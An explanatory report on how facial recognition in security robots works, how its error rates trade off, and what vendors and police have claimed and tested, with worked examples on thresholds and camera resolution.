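# Facial recognition in security robots: how it identifies staff, intruders and listed people, how often it errs, and what the law allows

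## How a machine matches a face

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the scientific academies that advise the US government, describes facial recognition as software that connects an image of a face to an identity or to an entry in a database. People use it to unlock phones and pass border gates, and police forces and shops use it to look for people on a list. Some makers of security robots, the wheeled or legged machines that patrol car parks, warehouses and shopping centres, also sell it. The robot's camera photographs whoever comes near, and the software compares that face with stored pictures of employees, people the site has banned, or people the police want.

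Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic face recognition system in 1973. Early programs compared the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, with limited success. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) dates the big change to the 2010s, when developers stopped choosing by hand what to measure and began to train neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, on large collections of labelled photographs.

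A security camera can also do several things that look like facial recognition but aren't. Person detection draws a box around anything shaped like a human. It needs no stored faces and gives the same result for a manager as for a burglar, so a robot that raises an alarm whenever a human figure appears in a locked warehouse at night may not use facial recognition at all. Face detection finds the faces in a picture without determining whose they are. Face analysis guesses a person's sex, age or mood from a single picture. In its *Face Technology Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now tests face recognition and face analysis in separate programmes.

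### From camera frame to match

The National Academies divide a face recognition algorithm into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), an essay that argues for abolishing the technology, gives figures for how much each step shrinks the data.

One frame from a surveillance camera holds about 2 million pixel values. The detector searches the frame for faces and marks five points on each: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, resizes and crops the picture so that these points land in the same places every time. This step, called alignment, removes differences in tilt and size that are unrelated to the person's identity. It produces a square of 112 by 112 pixels (12,544 in all), a format that *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) helped make common.

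A neural network turns the square into a template, which is a list of numbers. The system that Deng and colleagues built produces 512 numbers per face, which took between 9 and 15 milliseconds on their 2018 hardware. No single number stands for the nose or the eyebrows. Kim and colleagues point out that the network blends everything visible, including scars, expression and age, into the list, which makes it hard to work out afterwards why two faces matched. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, NIST's test of searches through large databases, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) found templates ranging from under 100 bytes to over four kilobytes, each in a format private to its developer. A site that changes supplier will therefore need the original photographs again.

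The stored templates form the gallery. On a robot this may be a staff gallery, which holds templates of people allowed on the site, or a watch list, which holds templates of people whose presence should raise an alert. The newly captured face is the probe. The comparator compares the probe's template with each template in the gallery and computes a similarity score, a number for how alike the two are. In systems like ArcFace, each template can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 in a space with 512 dimensions, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. To calculate the score, the computer only has to multiply the two templates number by number and add up the products.

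Finally, the system compares the best score with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system declares a match and returns the name. Otherwise it returns nothing. The score is not a probability, so 0.63 does not mean a 63% chance that the two pictures show the same person. Some products report a "confidence" for each match, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that this may not correspond to the true chance that the match is right.

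### How training works

The network learns which features to measure from examples. In the simplest form of training, the developer feeds in pairs of pictures and adjusts the network's numbers slightly after each pair, so that the similarity score goes up if the pictures show the same person and down if they show different people.

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, gave this idea an exact form. They trained on triplets: an anchor picture *a*, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. Writing f for the function that turns a picture into a template, they wanted every triplet to satisfy

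‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between two templates. The squared distance from the anchor to the other person's picture must exceed the squared distance to the same person's picture by at least 0.2. A triplet that already meets this condition changes nothing in the network. Most random triplets do meet it, so the three Google researchers had to search each batch for triplets in which the other person's template lay close to the anchor's. They trained the network on 100 to 200 million face pictures of about 8 million people.

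Most developers now set up training as a naming task instead, and *FunFace* (2026) confirms that this family of methods is still the usual one. The network gets a picture and has to pick which person in the training set it shows. One of the sets that Deng and colleagues used had 85,000 people. Each person has a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the template of any picture of them should point that way. Call the angle between the template and that direction θ. Ordinary training of this kind rewards a large cos θ for the right person. Deng and colleagues replaced this with cos(θ + 0.5), for the right person only, which adds 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, to the angle. To score well, a template now has to be clearly closer to the right person's direction than to anyone else's. This draws pictures of the same person together and separates different people. During training, the typical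 angle between a picture's template and its own person's direction fell from about 90 degrees to about 30.

A network trained to name 85,000 people from the internet can also recognise a night guard who was not among them. Deng and colleagues discard the naming layer after training and keep only the part that turns a face into 512 numbers. Training has tuned that part to respond to whatever separates one person from another, while changing little with lighting, camera angle or, up to a point, age. Researchers check that this works for new faces by testing on people who were absent from training. Schroff and colleagues held back about a million pictures for this purpose, and Deng and colleagues removed anyone who appeared in both the training and test sets. How well the network handles new faces depends on the training pictures, and the Federation of American Scientists names unbalanced collections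 as one cause of higher error rates for some groups.

To add a new guard to a security robot's staff gallery, the site runs a photograph through the network and stores the result, with no new training. Grother and colleagues note that training on a customer's own pictures is unusual, and that the software normally stays unchanged between installation and the next upgrade.

### Checking a claim and searching for a name

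Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. When an employee taps a badge at a door and looks into a camera, the software compares one probe with one template to decide whether they match. Identification is the harder task of working out who someone is when they haven't claimed an identity, such as a person walking past a patrolling robot. The software has to search the whole gallery, which may not contain that person.

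A search is harder when the person may not be in the gallery of stored faces, because some stored face is always the most similar one. If a computer looks for the closest of 500 templates to a delivery driver's face, it will find one, whoever the driver is. This isn't a problem if everybody the system sees is in the gallery, but Grother and colleagues consider such cases rare. One of their few examples is a cruise ship, where the database holds every passenger. A robot in a shopping-centre car park is close to the opposite extreme, because most of the people it passes may be in no gallery at all. When a system searches a watch list, the correct result is usually an empty list, according to Grother and colleagues.

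Researchers call this the open-set problem, and some tests imitate it. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) enrolled 3,000 people and drew most of its probe images from people who were not enrolled. *Watchlist Challenge* (2024) also requires that when the detector mistakes something else for a face, the system treat it as an unknown person rather than assign it a name.

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how arbitrary the "best match" is for someone who is not in the gallery. The researchers searched police-style portraits of Black men against a gallery of 12,926 people, using ten copies of one model that differed only in their random starting numbers. When the man was in the gallery and the picture was good, the ten copies almost always agreed on the name. When he was not in the gallery,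 they returned more than four different names on average, all of them wrong.

### Counting the errors

Suppose Ada, Bruno and Chen are on a watch list, and they and seven strangers walk past the robot. The software runs ten searches of three comparisons each, 30 in total. Three comparisons pair a person with their own template, and the other 27 pair a person with someone else's.

Now some invented scores. Ada scores 0.82 against her own template and Bruno 0.58 against his. Chen has pulled a cap down and manages only 0.41. One stranger looks rather like Bruno and scores 0.63 against Bruno's template, while another scores 0.47 against Chen's. Every other comparison between two different people comes out below 0.30. With the threshold at 0.50, the three standard error rates are:

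- **False match rate (FMR)**, the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly declares a match. Here it is 1 in 27, or 3.7%.
- **False positive identification rate (FPIR)**, the share of searches for people not in the gallery that wrongly return a match. Here it is 1 in 7, or 14%.
- **False negative identification rate (FNIR)**, the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them. Here it is 1 in 3, or 33%, because the system misses Chen.

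The FMR and the FPIR both describe the mistake made with Bruno's lookalike. The FMR is lower because it is measured per comparison rather than per search, and each search makes several comparisons. A longer watch list gives every passer-by more chances to resemble somebody on it. A seller who quotes the FMR is therefore using the more flattering figure. Grother and colleagues count a miss whatever its cause, so their FNIR includes faces that the detector never found as well as those that scored too low.

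Moving the threshold changes all three rates:

| Threshold | Listed people found | Strangers wrongly matched | FNIR | FPIR | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 0% | 29% | 7.4% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 33% | 14% | 3.7% |
| 0.70 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 67% | 0% | 0% |

No threshold gets all ten people right, because the lookalike scores higher than both Bruno and Chen. A better model or picture might separate the scores, but changing the threshold only changes which kind of mistake the site gets more of. Detectives with one photograph from a robbery can avoid this choice by setting the threshold to zero and checking a list of candidates by hand. That doesn't work for a robot that sends an alert for each match, because every search for a person outside the gallery then returns false candidates and the FPIR is 100%.

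The effect of an error depends on which gallery the robot searches. If it searches a watch list, a false positive sends a guard after an innocent passer-by, and a false negative lets a banned person through. If it searches a staff gallery and reports anyone it cannot match as an intruder, a false negative sends a guard to question a member of staff, and a false positive lets an intruder through as an employee. Raising the threshold produces fewer alerts with a watch list but more with a staff gallery.

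A further weakness of the staff arrangement is that "no match" is weak evidence that someone is a stranger. Grother and colleagues point out that face recognition algorithms are not built to establish that two pictures show different people, since a low score can come from a different face or from a bad picture of the same one.

It is also hard to choose one threshold that keeps working. Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, called it a "widespread misconception" that thresholding the kind of score used for verification is a good way to handle unknown people, and got better results by converting scores into probabilities with a statistical model. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold on clean portraits and then blurred or shrank the probe images. The system still rejected nearly everyone who was not in the gallery, but when the images were bad enough it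 accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were. These tests used laboratory images and no robot, but a security robot that failed in the same way would report almost all staff as intruders.

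## What security robots are asked to recognise, and which ones do it

Site owners may want a face-matching robot to recognise staff, so that guards don't stop night-shift workers, and to report everyone else as a possible intruder. In places open to the public, the robot's job is usually to find listed people in a crowd, such as shoplifters banned from a shopping centre or suspects wanted by the police.

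The two kinds of error mean something different in each job:

| Job | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising staff | The software takes an intruder for an employee, and the intruder passes | The software fails to recognise an employee, and a guard may challenge them |
| Reporting intruders | The robot raises an alert about someone who is allowed on the site | An intruder causes no alert |
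| Finding listed people | The robot raises a false alert, which accuses a bystander | A listed person walks past and nobody notices |

Security robots usually recognise staff and report intruders using the same search of one staff gallery, so the top two rows largely describe the same events with the labels swapped. If the software mistakes a burglar for the warehouse manager, the error is a false positive in recognising staff and a false negative in reporting intruders. A seller's promise of "few false positives" therefore has no clear meaning unless the buyer knows which job it refers to.

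Reporting intruders also produces alerts about people who may have every right to be there, such as a plumber, a courier, a job applicant or an employee who started that morning. Even a perfectly accurate algorithm would report them if they were not in the staff gallery. Such alerts should be rare at a fenced electricity substation at three in the morning, when few unexpected visitors turn up, but in a shopping centre nearly everybody is a stranger, and an alert for each of them would be useless.

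Robots in public places check faces against watch lists, where a false match affects a bystander who may not know that the robot matches faces.

### Telling staff from strangers

Gamma 2 Robotics, a start-up in Colorado, wanted its patrol robot, RAMSEE, to recognise staff so that it would not treat them as intruders. It also wanted the robot to spot former workers whom the site wanted to keep out. RAMSEE carried a high-definition camera and a thermal camera on a swivelling head. In *Robotic Security*, an undated article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the company's chief robotics officer, Francis Govers III, listed face recognition among the improvements still in development.

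If a site leaves a dismissed employee's template in the staff gallery, the robot will let that person through. If the site deletes the template, the robot will treat the person as unknown. The guard will learn that the person used to work there and has been ordered to stay away only if the site moves the template to a watch list.

SMP Robotics, which makes wheeled outdoor patrol robots, has made bigger claims over a longer period. Ball (2017), in *SMP Robotics Unveils Security Robots with Enhanced AI*, reported that the company's S5 robot could detect security guards' uniforms, recognise company executives' faces and tell the executives from intruders. SMP had shown a prototype at a trade fair in Las Vegas. Recognising uniforms lets a robot pick out guards without enrolling their faces, but it doesn't identify the wearer, who could be an intruder.

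SMP Robotics' *Security Robots* describes the company's range year by year. The 2019 models could capture the faces of people looking towards the camera and recognise them through a cloud service, so matching needed a network connection. By 2021, according to the company, the robots could "detect strangers" and message a guard without anyone watching a screen. One model for private houses offered "face recognition for personnel identification". In its 2025 text about the current S5.3, the company promises early detection of anomalies and checks on whether guards keep to their shifts and routes, but does not mention faces. SMP Robotics gives no error rate for any of these functions.

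Prosegur, a security company, went further in its marketing of its robot dog, Yellow. Biometric Update's *Prosegur, Knightscope add facial recognition to physical security robots* (September 2022) reported that Yellow had facial recognition and could "reportedly" tell "friend or foe" and alert guards over a 5G connection. Prosegur had already shown Yellow at the Rock in Rio festival in Lisbon and the Madrid Open tennis tournament.

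To tell "friend or foe" by face, a robot needs a staff gallery for the friends and a watch list for the foes. Almost everyone at a music festival is in neither, so the slogan's two categories leave them out.

### Looking for listed people

Most of the documented uses involve watch lists, and many of the machines don't move. In April 2019 Knightscope, which makes patrol robots, announced a trial version of face matching for its K1, a stationary machine that it calls a robot. Clients could load pictures of "known threats and persons of interest", and Knightscope said the purpose was to prevent workplace violence. Pechanga Resort Casino in Temecula, California, had been testing the software. Knightscope called the test successful but did not publish how many people were on the list, how many alerts the K1 raised or how many of those were wrong.

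The company then demonstrated the K1 at a trade show. Police Magazine's *Knightscope Adds Facial Recognition to K1 Security Robots* (2019) quotes the company as saying that visitors uploaded photographs of themselves and watched the K1 report them as they moved around the booth, and that it recognised one visitor despite dark sunglasses. This was an informal test for false negatives, with willing people and, presumably, decent photographs. It provides very little evidence about false alerts, which would have required counting how often the K1 identified visitors who had uploaded nothing.

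Biometric Update's September 2022 article describes a much larger gallery than three years earlier, with more than 75 million criminal law enforcement files. A feature for Knightscope's stationary K1 Tower and forthcoming K1 Hemisphere compared faces with these files and alerted the client to people with past convictions. The trade publication IPVM identified the database's supplier as Captis Intelligence and raised privacy concerns about it. Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, suggested that the feature might identify a terrorist at a port or a sexual predator at a school.

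This is very different from a casino loading photographs of people who have threatened its staff. Each visitor is compared with 75 million entries, any of which could match falsely. Even a correct match may be of little use to a guard, since it shows that the visitor once had dealings with the police, not that they have done anything wrong on this site.

Casinos also want to recognise valued customers. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition-equipped robot dog to prowl US sporting venue*, from September 2023, reported that Knightscope would install a K1 Tower in an unnamed Californian casino. The company said the machine could have facial recognition to spot known trespassers, high rollers and "advantage players", who use skill to gain an edge over the house. Mistaking an ordinary customer for a trespasser could get them thrown out, a more serious error than mistaking them for a high roller.

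The best-documented case of a mobile Knightscope robot comes from Huntington Park, a city in Southern California. According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, the city agreed in November 2018 to a three-year, $240,000 lease of a K5, a three-wheeled patrol robot. Quartz, drawing on records that the non-profit MuckRock obtained, reported that the robot began work in June 2019. Knightscope's sales material said that the robot photographed pedestrians' faces and that the system could compare these, along with number plates and the identifiers of people's phones, with "a 'black' or 'unwanted' list". The company would send an alert if the K5 detected someone on the list. *What the Watchbot Sees* instead describes the faces used for comparison as coming from police databases of people of interest.

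Quartz states that the K5 was using facial recognition, but the passages it quotes come from a brochure. Knightscope's announcement two months before the robot started work offered face matching on the K1 and did not mention the K5. The records are good evidence of what the company offered the police, but weaker evidence that the K5 ever matched a pedestrian to a name, and Quartz reports no alerts. It reports that the city paid $8,000 a month instead of the projected $6,000, less a refund of $1,066 for four days in June when the robot was out of action.

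A September 2023 Biometric Update article also leaves it unclear whether Mercedes-Benz Stadium in Atlanta planned to use facial recognition on its robot dog, Benzie, or whose faces it would look for. The article says Benzie would patrol 11 acres in 30-minute shifts and send back live video. Asylon Robotics built the dog by adding its own software and equipment to Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Asylon's list of what the product can do, as given in the article, includes facial recognition, reading number plates and sniffing for explosives.

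Police forces and city authorities abroad have made bolder claims. eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous ‘Spherical’ Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026) describes the RT-G, a 125-kilogram ball from Logon Technology in Shenzhen that patrols streets alongside officers and can, according to the article, identify known criminals by face. It can also carry net guns and tear gas, which would make a false alert more dangerous than one that only leads a guard to question the wrong person. Much of the article relies on videos from 2024 and statements by the robot's developers, and eWeek concludes that the robot does not prove autonomous enforcement is ready for everyday use.

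In March 2024, Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority began testing a robot whose task fits none of the three jobs. At a public beach, it looked for cyclists and scooter riders who broke the rules, for instance by riding without a helmet or carrying too many passengers. According to Biometric Update's *Dubai deploys AI robot police for scofflaw cyclists*, the system would then use the rider's face to find their Emirates identity card. Riders did not have to be on a watch list, because the system would search the population's identity records after detecting an offence. A false positive would therefore identify an innocent resident as the offender.

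The authority issued no fines during the trial and said it was studying how often the face matching went wrong. No other operator described here announced plans to measure this. A published result from Dubai would be more useful than all the product descriptions above, because it would be a count of errors made by a working robot.

404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, which covers a 2026 investigation by the non-profit outlet Proof News, reports at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The count includes robots with and without face matching, so it can't show that facial recognition caused the cancellations. The city of Dublin, Ohio, ended its trial in May 2026 and said the robot had not identified any criminal incidents.

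### What Knightscope sells now

Knightscope's current range includes much less face matching than the company's history suggests. *The Autonomous Security Force*, its product list advertising a September 2026 trade show, describes the K5 as detecting people, devices and number plates, but doesn't mention faces. The K7, a larger robot for rough ground, will detect people, vehicles and number plates.

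Knightscope (2025) expected the first K7s to go to customers in the second half of 2026, but the product list still has the robot under development. SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope Autonomous Security Force* describes the K7 as part of a package with software, remote analysts and licensed human guards.

Among these products, only the K1 Hemisphere is advertised with facial recognition. It is a fixed device that clients install at eye level at an entrance. Its one-line summary includes "plate/facial recognition", but the list of functions underneath covers only people, vehicles and number plates. When discussing what Knightscope may later integrate into its other products, Uncrewed Systems Technology also reports that the Hemisphere can match faces, for example to announce a VIP's arrival.

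The American company best known for robots that recognise faces now advertises the feature on a stationary device, without explaining why. One likely explanation is that people approach an entrance one or two at a time and roughly face the camera, whereas a patrolling robot films them from any distance and angle. Buyers who remember the K5 from the Huntington Park headlines cannot assume that one ordered today will match faces.

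### Robots that do not match faces

During the 2026 football World Cup, a TikTok video claimed that robot dogs in Dallas were scanning faces to check ticket holders. Boston Dynamics replied, "The robots do not have facial recognition capabilities" (Deseret News, 2026). The company said its Spot robots were inspecting stadium perimeters and helping security staff with suspicious packages. eWeek's *World Cup 'Robot Dogs' Put Stadium Security Tech on Display*, citing Reuters, adds that FIFA confirmed this and that some of the posts behind the rumour used edited video. Boston Dynamics staff repeated the denial in an interview with The Robot Report.

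The maker and its customer both had an interest in calming the public, but their accounts agree, and the opposing claim came from misleading social media posts. Statement's *Little Dog Is Watching You* describes a plausible way for the robots to work without facial recognition, in which they report people in restricted areas and operators watching live video at consoles decide whether to raise the alarm.

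Boston Dynamics's denial covers only the Spot robots it supplied to FIFA for the World Cup. The robot dog in Atlanta was also a Spot, and Asylon listed facial recognition among the robot's abilities. Other companies can fit a Spot with their own cameras and software, so finding out whether a particular one matches faces means asking whoever equipped and operates it.

New York's police tested a K5, the same model of robot as Huntington Park's, without face matching. The two-month trial began in 2023 in the Times Square subway station, where the robot worked from midnight to six in the morning with a police officer beside it. According to the City of New York's *Mayor Adams Makes Public Safety-Related Announcement*, Mayor Eric Adams told reporters that the robot would record video but no sound and "will not use facial recognition". The police department's transit chief, Michael Kemper, repeated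 this and said that the department would handle the video under the same guidelines as its other technology. WABC's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station* reported in February 2024 that the trial was over.

Privacy campaigners were not reassured. William Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told Enhari, a reporter for the NYCity News Service, that the police could feed the robot's footage into the facial recognition systems they already had. This is consistent with what the mayor said, because a robot may match no faces on patrol and still record video from which a detective later takes an image to search. Kemper's promise that the usual rules would apply did not resolve the campaigners' concern, which was about the department's usual practice. A statement that a robot "does not use facial recognition" may cover only what it does live and leave out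 later searches of its recordings.

Singapore's police have used patrol robots at Changi Airport's Terminal 4 since April 2023, and have been testing a newer robot that officers can ride there since July 2025. The three police descriptions cited here neither mention face matching nor rule it out. Singapore Police Force's *Operationalisation Of Patrol Robots At Changi Airport Terminal 4* (2023) lists speakers, a display panel, blinkers, a siren, and a camera on an extendable mast. Singapore Police Force's *Police Patrol Robots in Action* (2023) adds that the mast reaches 2.3 metres, that the camera sees in all directions, and that the public can press a button to talk to an officer. For the newer robot, Singapore Police Force's *GIBSON* (2025) lists laser, depth and sonar sensors used for navigation.

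Nothing published seems to show that the airport robots match faces, but, as in New York, their video could be useful to a system that does. Descriptions detailed enough to list the robots' blinkers would probably have mentioned face matching, although a police force might prefer not to disclose it. Singapore's authorities are willing to use facial recognition elsewhere. The Taipei Times (2021) reported trials there of lampposts with facial recognition, as well as a trial of patrol robots that broadcast warnings about "undesirable social behavior". K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told parliament that police may use facial recognition on CCTV footage even in cases of petty theft (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Whether Police Deploy Facial Recognition Technology to Identify Perpetrators of Petty Crimes*, 2025).

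### Doing the job without faces

Much of what patrol robots look for does not involve faces. Kingson (2023), in *Robots are your new office security guard*, describes Cobalt Robotics machines that patrol office buildings at three miles an hour, checking for problems such as broken fire alarms and suspicious activity. University of Liverpool's *Robot Dogs at the World Cup* (2026) argues that robots at big events should "focus on conditions, not identities", and gives blocked corridors and growing congestion as examples.

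The simplest way to spot intruders is to detect any person at hours when the site should be empty. The robot alerts the guard that somebody is there, and where, and the guard can usually look at a live picture. The person doesn't have to be close to the robot or facing it. SMP Robotics claims that its robot for private houses detects people up to 100 metres away, whereas its 2019 description of face capture covers only people who face the camera.

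The guard can't tell from the alert whether the person is a burglar or a cleaner working late. This hardly matters on a site that closes at eight for the night, because anyone inside should be checked. On a site with a night shift, the robot would report every employee it met, and the guards would soon stop paying attention. Sites between these extremes can often solve the problem by switching on the alarm only in areas and at hours when nobody is scheduled to work. Most of the remaining false alerts occur when somebody stays late without telling anyone.

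Another option is to ask for a badge. A valid badge shows that the site issued it to somebody with permission to be there, but not that this is the person holding it, because people lend, lose and steal badges. A badge check also takes time and needs cooperation. But the guard learns more from a refusal than from a failed face match, since an employee with a badge has little reason to refuse.

Robots are not necessarily good at scanning badges. San Antonio International Airport tried a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024, then turned down a one-year lease at $21,000. Airport spokesperson Ana Flores told Proof News, as 404 Media reports, that the robot struggled to scan badges, communicate and find its way around, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. This was one model at one airport, but it suggests that badges are not always the easy option, and a fixed reader at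 the door may do the job better.

A badge can also make face matching safer. If a staff gallery holds 500 people, an intruder without a badge could be let in by looking enough like any one of them. If the intruder presents a stolen badge, the software can run a verification against that employee's template alone, so resembling any of the other 499 doesn't help. However, everybody then has to stop and present a badge, which many buyers hoped face matching would make unnecessary.

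With radio tags, employees don't have to stop to be identified. A tag in a badge or jacket sends back a number when a reader's signal reaches it, and SMP Robotics offers a custom patrol robot with such a reader. This works in the dark, and when the employee is masked or facing away. It shows the guard that an employee's tag is nearby, but not who is carrying it. If two people stand together and the robot reads one tag, it may not be able to tell which of them has it. An intruder could therefore pass by staying close to an employee, unless the software also compares the number of people with the number of tags. The tag reader also can't distinguish an employee who left their tag in a locker from an intruder.

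The K5's detection of phones and number plates has the same limit, because it identifies a device or a car and not the person using it. Face matching has one advantage over all of these methods, because people can't lend their face to someone else or leave it behind. How much that matters on a private site depends on how often people there misuse badges, which the site's records may show.

The alternatives to face matching mostly fail for watch lists. In a shopping centre only staff carry staff badges, so the lack of one doesn't distinguish a banned shoplifter from other visitors. Detecting that a person is present is no use where hundreds are walking about. A number plate identifies the shoplifter only if they return in the same car, and a phone only if they bring the same one with its signal switched on. Otherwise the site has to choose between face matching and guards who are good at remembering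 faces.

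## Getting a usable picture from a moving robot

A patrol robot films people who are walking, talking or looking at their phones, often at night, while it rolls over gravel. These pictures are harder to use than those from a passport gate, where travellers stand still in good light and look into the lens. NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, a report on software that developers submitted in December 2015, found faces much harder to recognise in video of people who aren't posing than in portrait photographs. Even finding the faces is difficult, because a scene may contain none or many, in a range of sizes.

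### What spoils the picture

A distant face takes up only a few pixels, and movement blurs them. Recognition can also fail on a large, sharp picture if the person is looking away, because turning the head hides one side of the face and makes the visible features appear closer together.

In *A 3D Face Modelling Approach for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition*, Grupp, Kopp and colleagues (2016) tried to correct for turned heads in pictures taken by a robot that works among people. Their program fitted a 3D head model to points on the face, turned the model to face forwards, and passed the result to a commercial matching program. When the stored photographs showed faces from the front, this reduced misses for heads turned by up to 70 degrees. When the stored photographs showed heads turned by 40 degrees, it performed worse than a commercial product that also filled in the hidden parts of the face.

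Newer software uses neural networks to fill in the hidden parts of a face. *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers* (2026) describes rebuilding frontal faces from drone photographs, and reports identification accuracy up to 82% higher than with the original pictures. But the hidden half of a rebuilt face is a guess. Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) warn in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* that software for repairing pictures can add false features and so make a face look like someone else's. A guard who compares a rebuilt face with the stored photograph could therefore see a likeness that the software created.

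A camera below eye level also views the face at a vertical angle. SMP Robotics' *Security robot S5.2 series*, a data sheet for the company's 2020 models, gives the robot's height as 1.32 m, so its cameras view most adults from below. If the lens is at the very top and the person's eyes are 1.6 m above the ground, the angle is about 8 degrees at 2 m and less than 2 degrees at 10 m. For a camera only 0.6 m above the ground, as on a small robot dog, the angle would be 27 degrees at 2 m, and the image would show more of the underside of the chin. Moving the robot back reduces the angle but also makes the face smaller in the image.

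Darkness affects the long-range zoom camera most. According to the data sheet, the S5.2's fixed cameras work in light as faint as 0.005 lux, but its zoom camera needs 0.1 lux, 20 times as much. SMP Robotics gives face recognition ranges only for daytime. The robot's infrared lamps light its route at night but may not light a face 50 m away. The newer S5.3 has a thermal camera that, according to SMP, detects people in total darkness, but a thermal image looks little like the staff photograph it would have to match. Bright light also causes problems. A low sun or a floodlight behind people turns their faces into silhouettes, and glasses can reflect a lamp and hide the eyes.

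Masks, scarves and hats also make faces harder to recognise. *On Effective Human-Robot Interaction Based on Recognition and Association* (Singh, 2016), a thesis on identifying criminals with a humanoid robot, studied 345 faces and found that 80% of the distinguishing features lay around the eyes, nose and mouth. That figure comes from an older matching method and won't carry over exactly to neural networks, but it suggests why a mask over the nose and mouth hinders recognition more than a woollen hat does, unless the hat covers the eyes.

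### From a distant figure to a face

The S5.2 data sheet describes how a robot can improve its chances of getting a frontal picture. The cheaper model, Promt, has six fixed cameras that together cover the full circle. The Picard adds a camera that swivels and zooms. On the Picard, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Software searches the video from the fixed cameras for human figures, by day at up to 25 m. The zoom camera scans the surroundings at varying zoom and can pick people out at up to 100 m.
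2. When the software finds somebody, the zoom camera swivels to follow them.
3. The software checks the pictures for a face seen from the front.
4. When it finds one, it marks the picture with a blue frame and sends the photograph to the guards through SMP's messaging service.

The steps that the data sheet describes as "face recognition" end with a photograph on a guard's phone. Somebody still has to search a gallery for a match to identify the person.

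The robot's software can keep the best frames of a person instead of sending the first frontal picture. Someone who walks towards a camera for ten seconds at 30 frames a second appears in 300 frames, and a few may show the person looking up with their eyes open under a lamp. To choose those frames, the software needs a quality score for each one. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) provides data for training such a score, with human quality ratings of 5,004 faces from real surveillance cameras, indoors, outdoors and inside vehicles, by day and night. The picture that looks clearest to a person may not give the best template, so a buyer should ask whether the supplier tested the score against actual matches.

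Another approach is to combine many poor frames into one template. Noise and blur partly cancel out because they differ from frame to frame, while the features of the face stay the same.

For either method, the software must identify which frames show the same person. A tracker does this by linking the position of a face or body in one frame to its position in the next. It can mix people up when they cross in front of each other. Liu and colleagues show a clip of three people in which a widely used tracker swapped identities after one person blocked the view of another. The researchers corrected the swap by also comparing each person's appearance before and after the blockage. On a robot, an uncorrected swap could attach one worker's name to another worker or blend two people's faces into a single template.

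Indoors, a robot can get a usable picture much more easily if it waits for people to come close. *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) describes a receptionist robot that ignores any face more than 135 cm away. It uses an ArcFace network for matching and, to save computing time, skips the comparison while a tracked face stays in the same position and orientation. The distance limit suits a reception desk, where visitors want to talk to the robot, but an intruder in a warehouse is unlikely to approach a robot and stay there.

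The S5.2 streams video over Wi-Fi or 4G at 2 or 4 megabits per second per channel, and heavy compression removes fine detail. It is better for the robot to crop the face from the original frame and send it as a still than for a distant server to search the compressed stream for faces.

### How many pixels reach the face

SMP's data sheet gives face recognition ranges of 2 m for the fixed cameras and 50 m for the zoom camera.

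Each fixed camera produces a picture 1,280 pixels wide. Assume that the six of them divide the circle equally, so that each covers 60 degrees. At a distance of *d* metres, the picture then takes in a strip 2 × *d* × tan 30° metres wide. Eyes are about 63 mm apart, the average that Igene, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection*, use in their own calculations. The number of pixels between the eyes is therefore

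1280 × 0.063 / (2 × *d* × tan 30°) ≈ 70 / *d*

In the camera's image, a person's eyes are 35 pixels apart at 2 m and only 7 pixels apart at 10 m. A face is about 150 mm wide, so at 10 m the whole face is 17 pixels across. The software has to stretch those pixels to fill most of a 112-pixel square before it can compute a template, which enlarges the face but adds no detail. A standing adult at 25 m is still about 75 pixels tall, so the camera can detect a person even though their eyes are less than 3 pixels apart.

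SMP states that the zoom camera has a picture width of 1,920 pixels and a 20-fold zoom, but does not give its field of view. If the field of view is 60 degrees at the widest setting, the picture at full zoom covers a twentieth of that width, which is 2.9 m at a distance of 50 m. That puts 42 pixels between the eyes. A widest setting of 50 degrees would give 52 pixels, and 70 degrees would give 35.

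| Distance | Pixels between the eyes, fixed camera | Pixels between the eyes, zoom camera at full zoom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 35 | not needed |
| 10 m | 7 | 210 |
| 25 m | 3 | 84 |
| 50 m | 1 | 42 |
| 100 m | less than 1 | 21 |

SMP's two ranges give similar pixel counts, so the company may have applied one standard to both cameras. Igene and colleagues cite a recommendation, from NIST and an international standard, of at least 90 pixels for a high-quality face picture. On these assumptions, the fixed cameras meet it only within 80 cm and the zoom camera only within 23 m. Matching can work with fewer pixels, so 50 m isn't absurd, but it assumes daylight and a person facing the robot. SMP Robotics' website now lists "Facial recognition up to 50 meters" among the standard features of its S5 robots, without the daytime condition or any test results.

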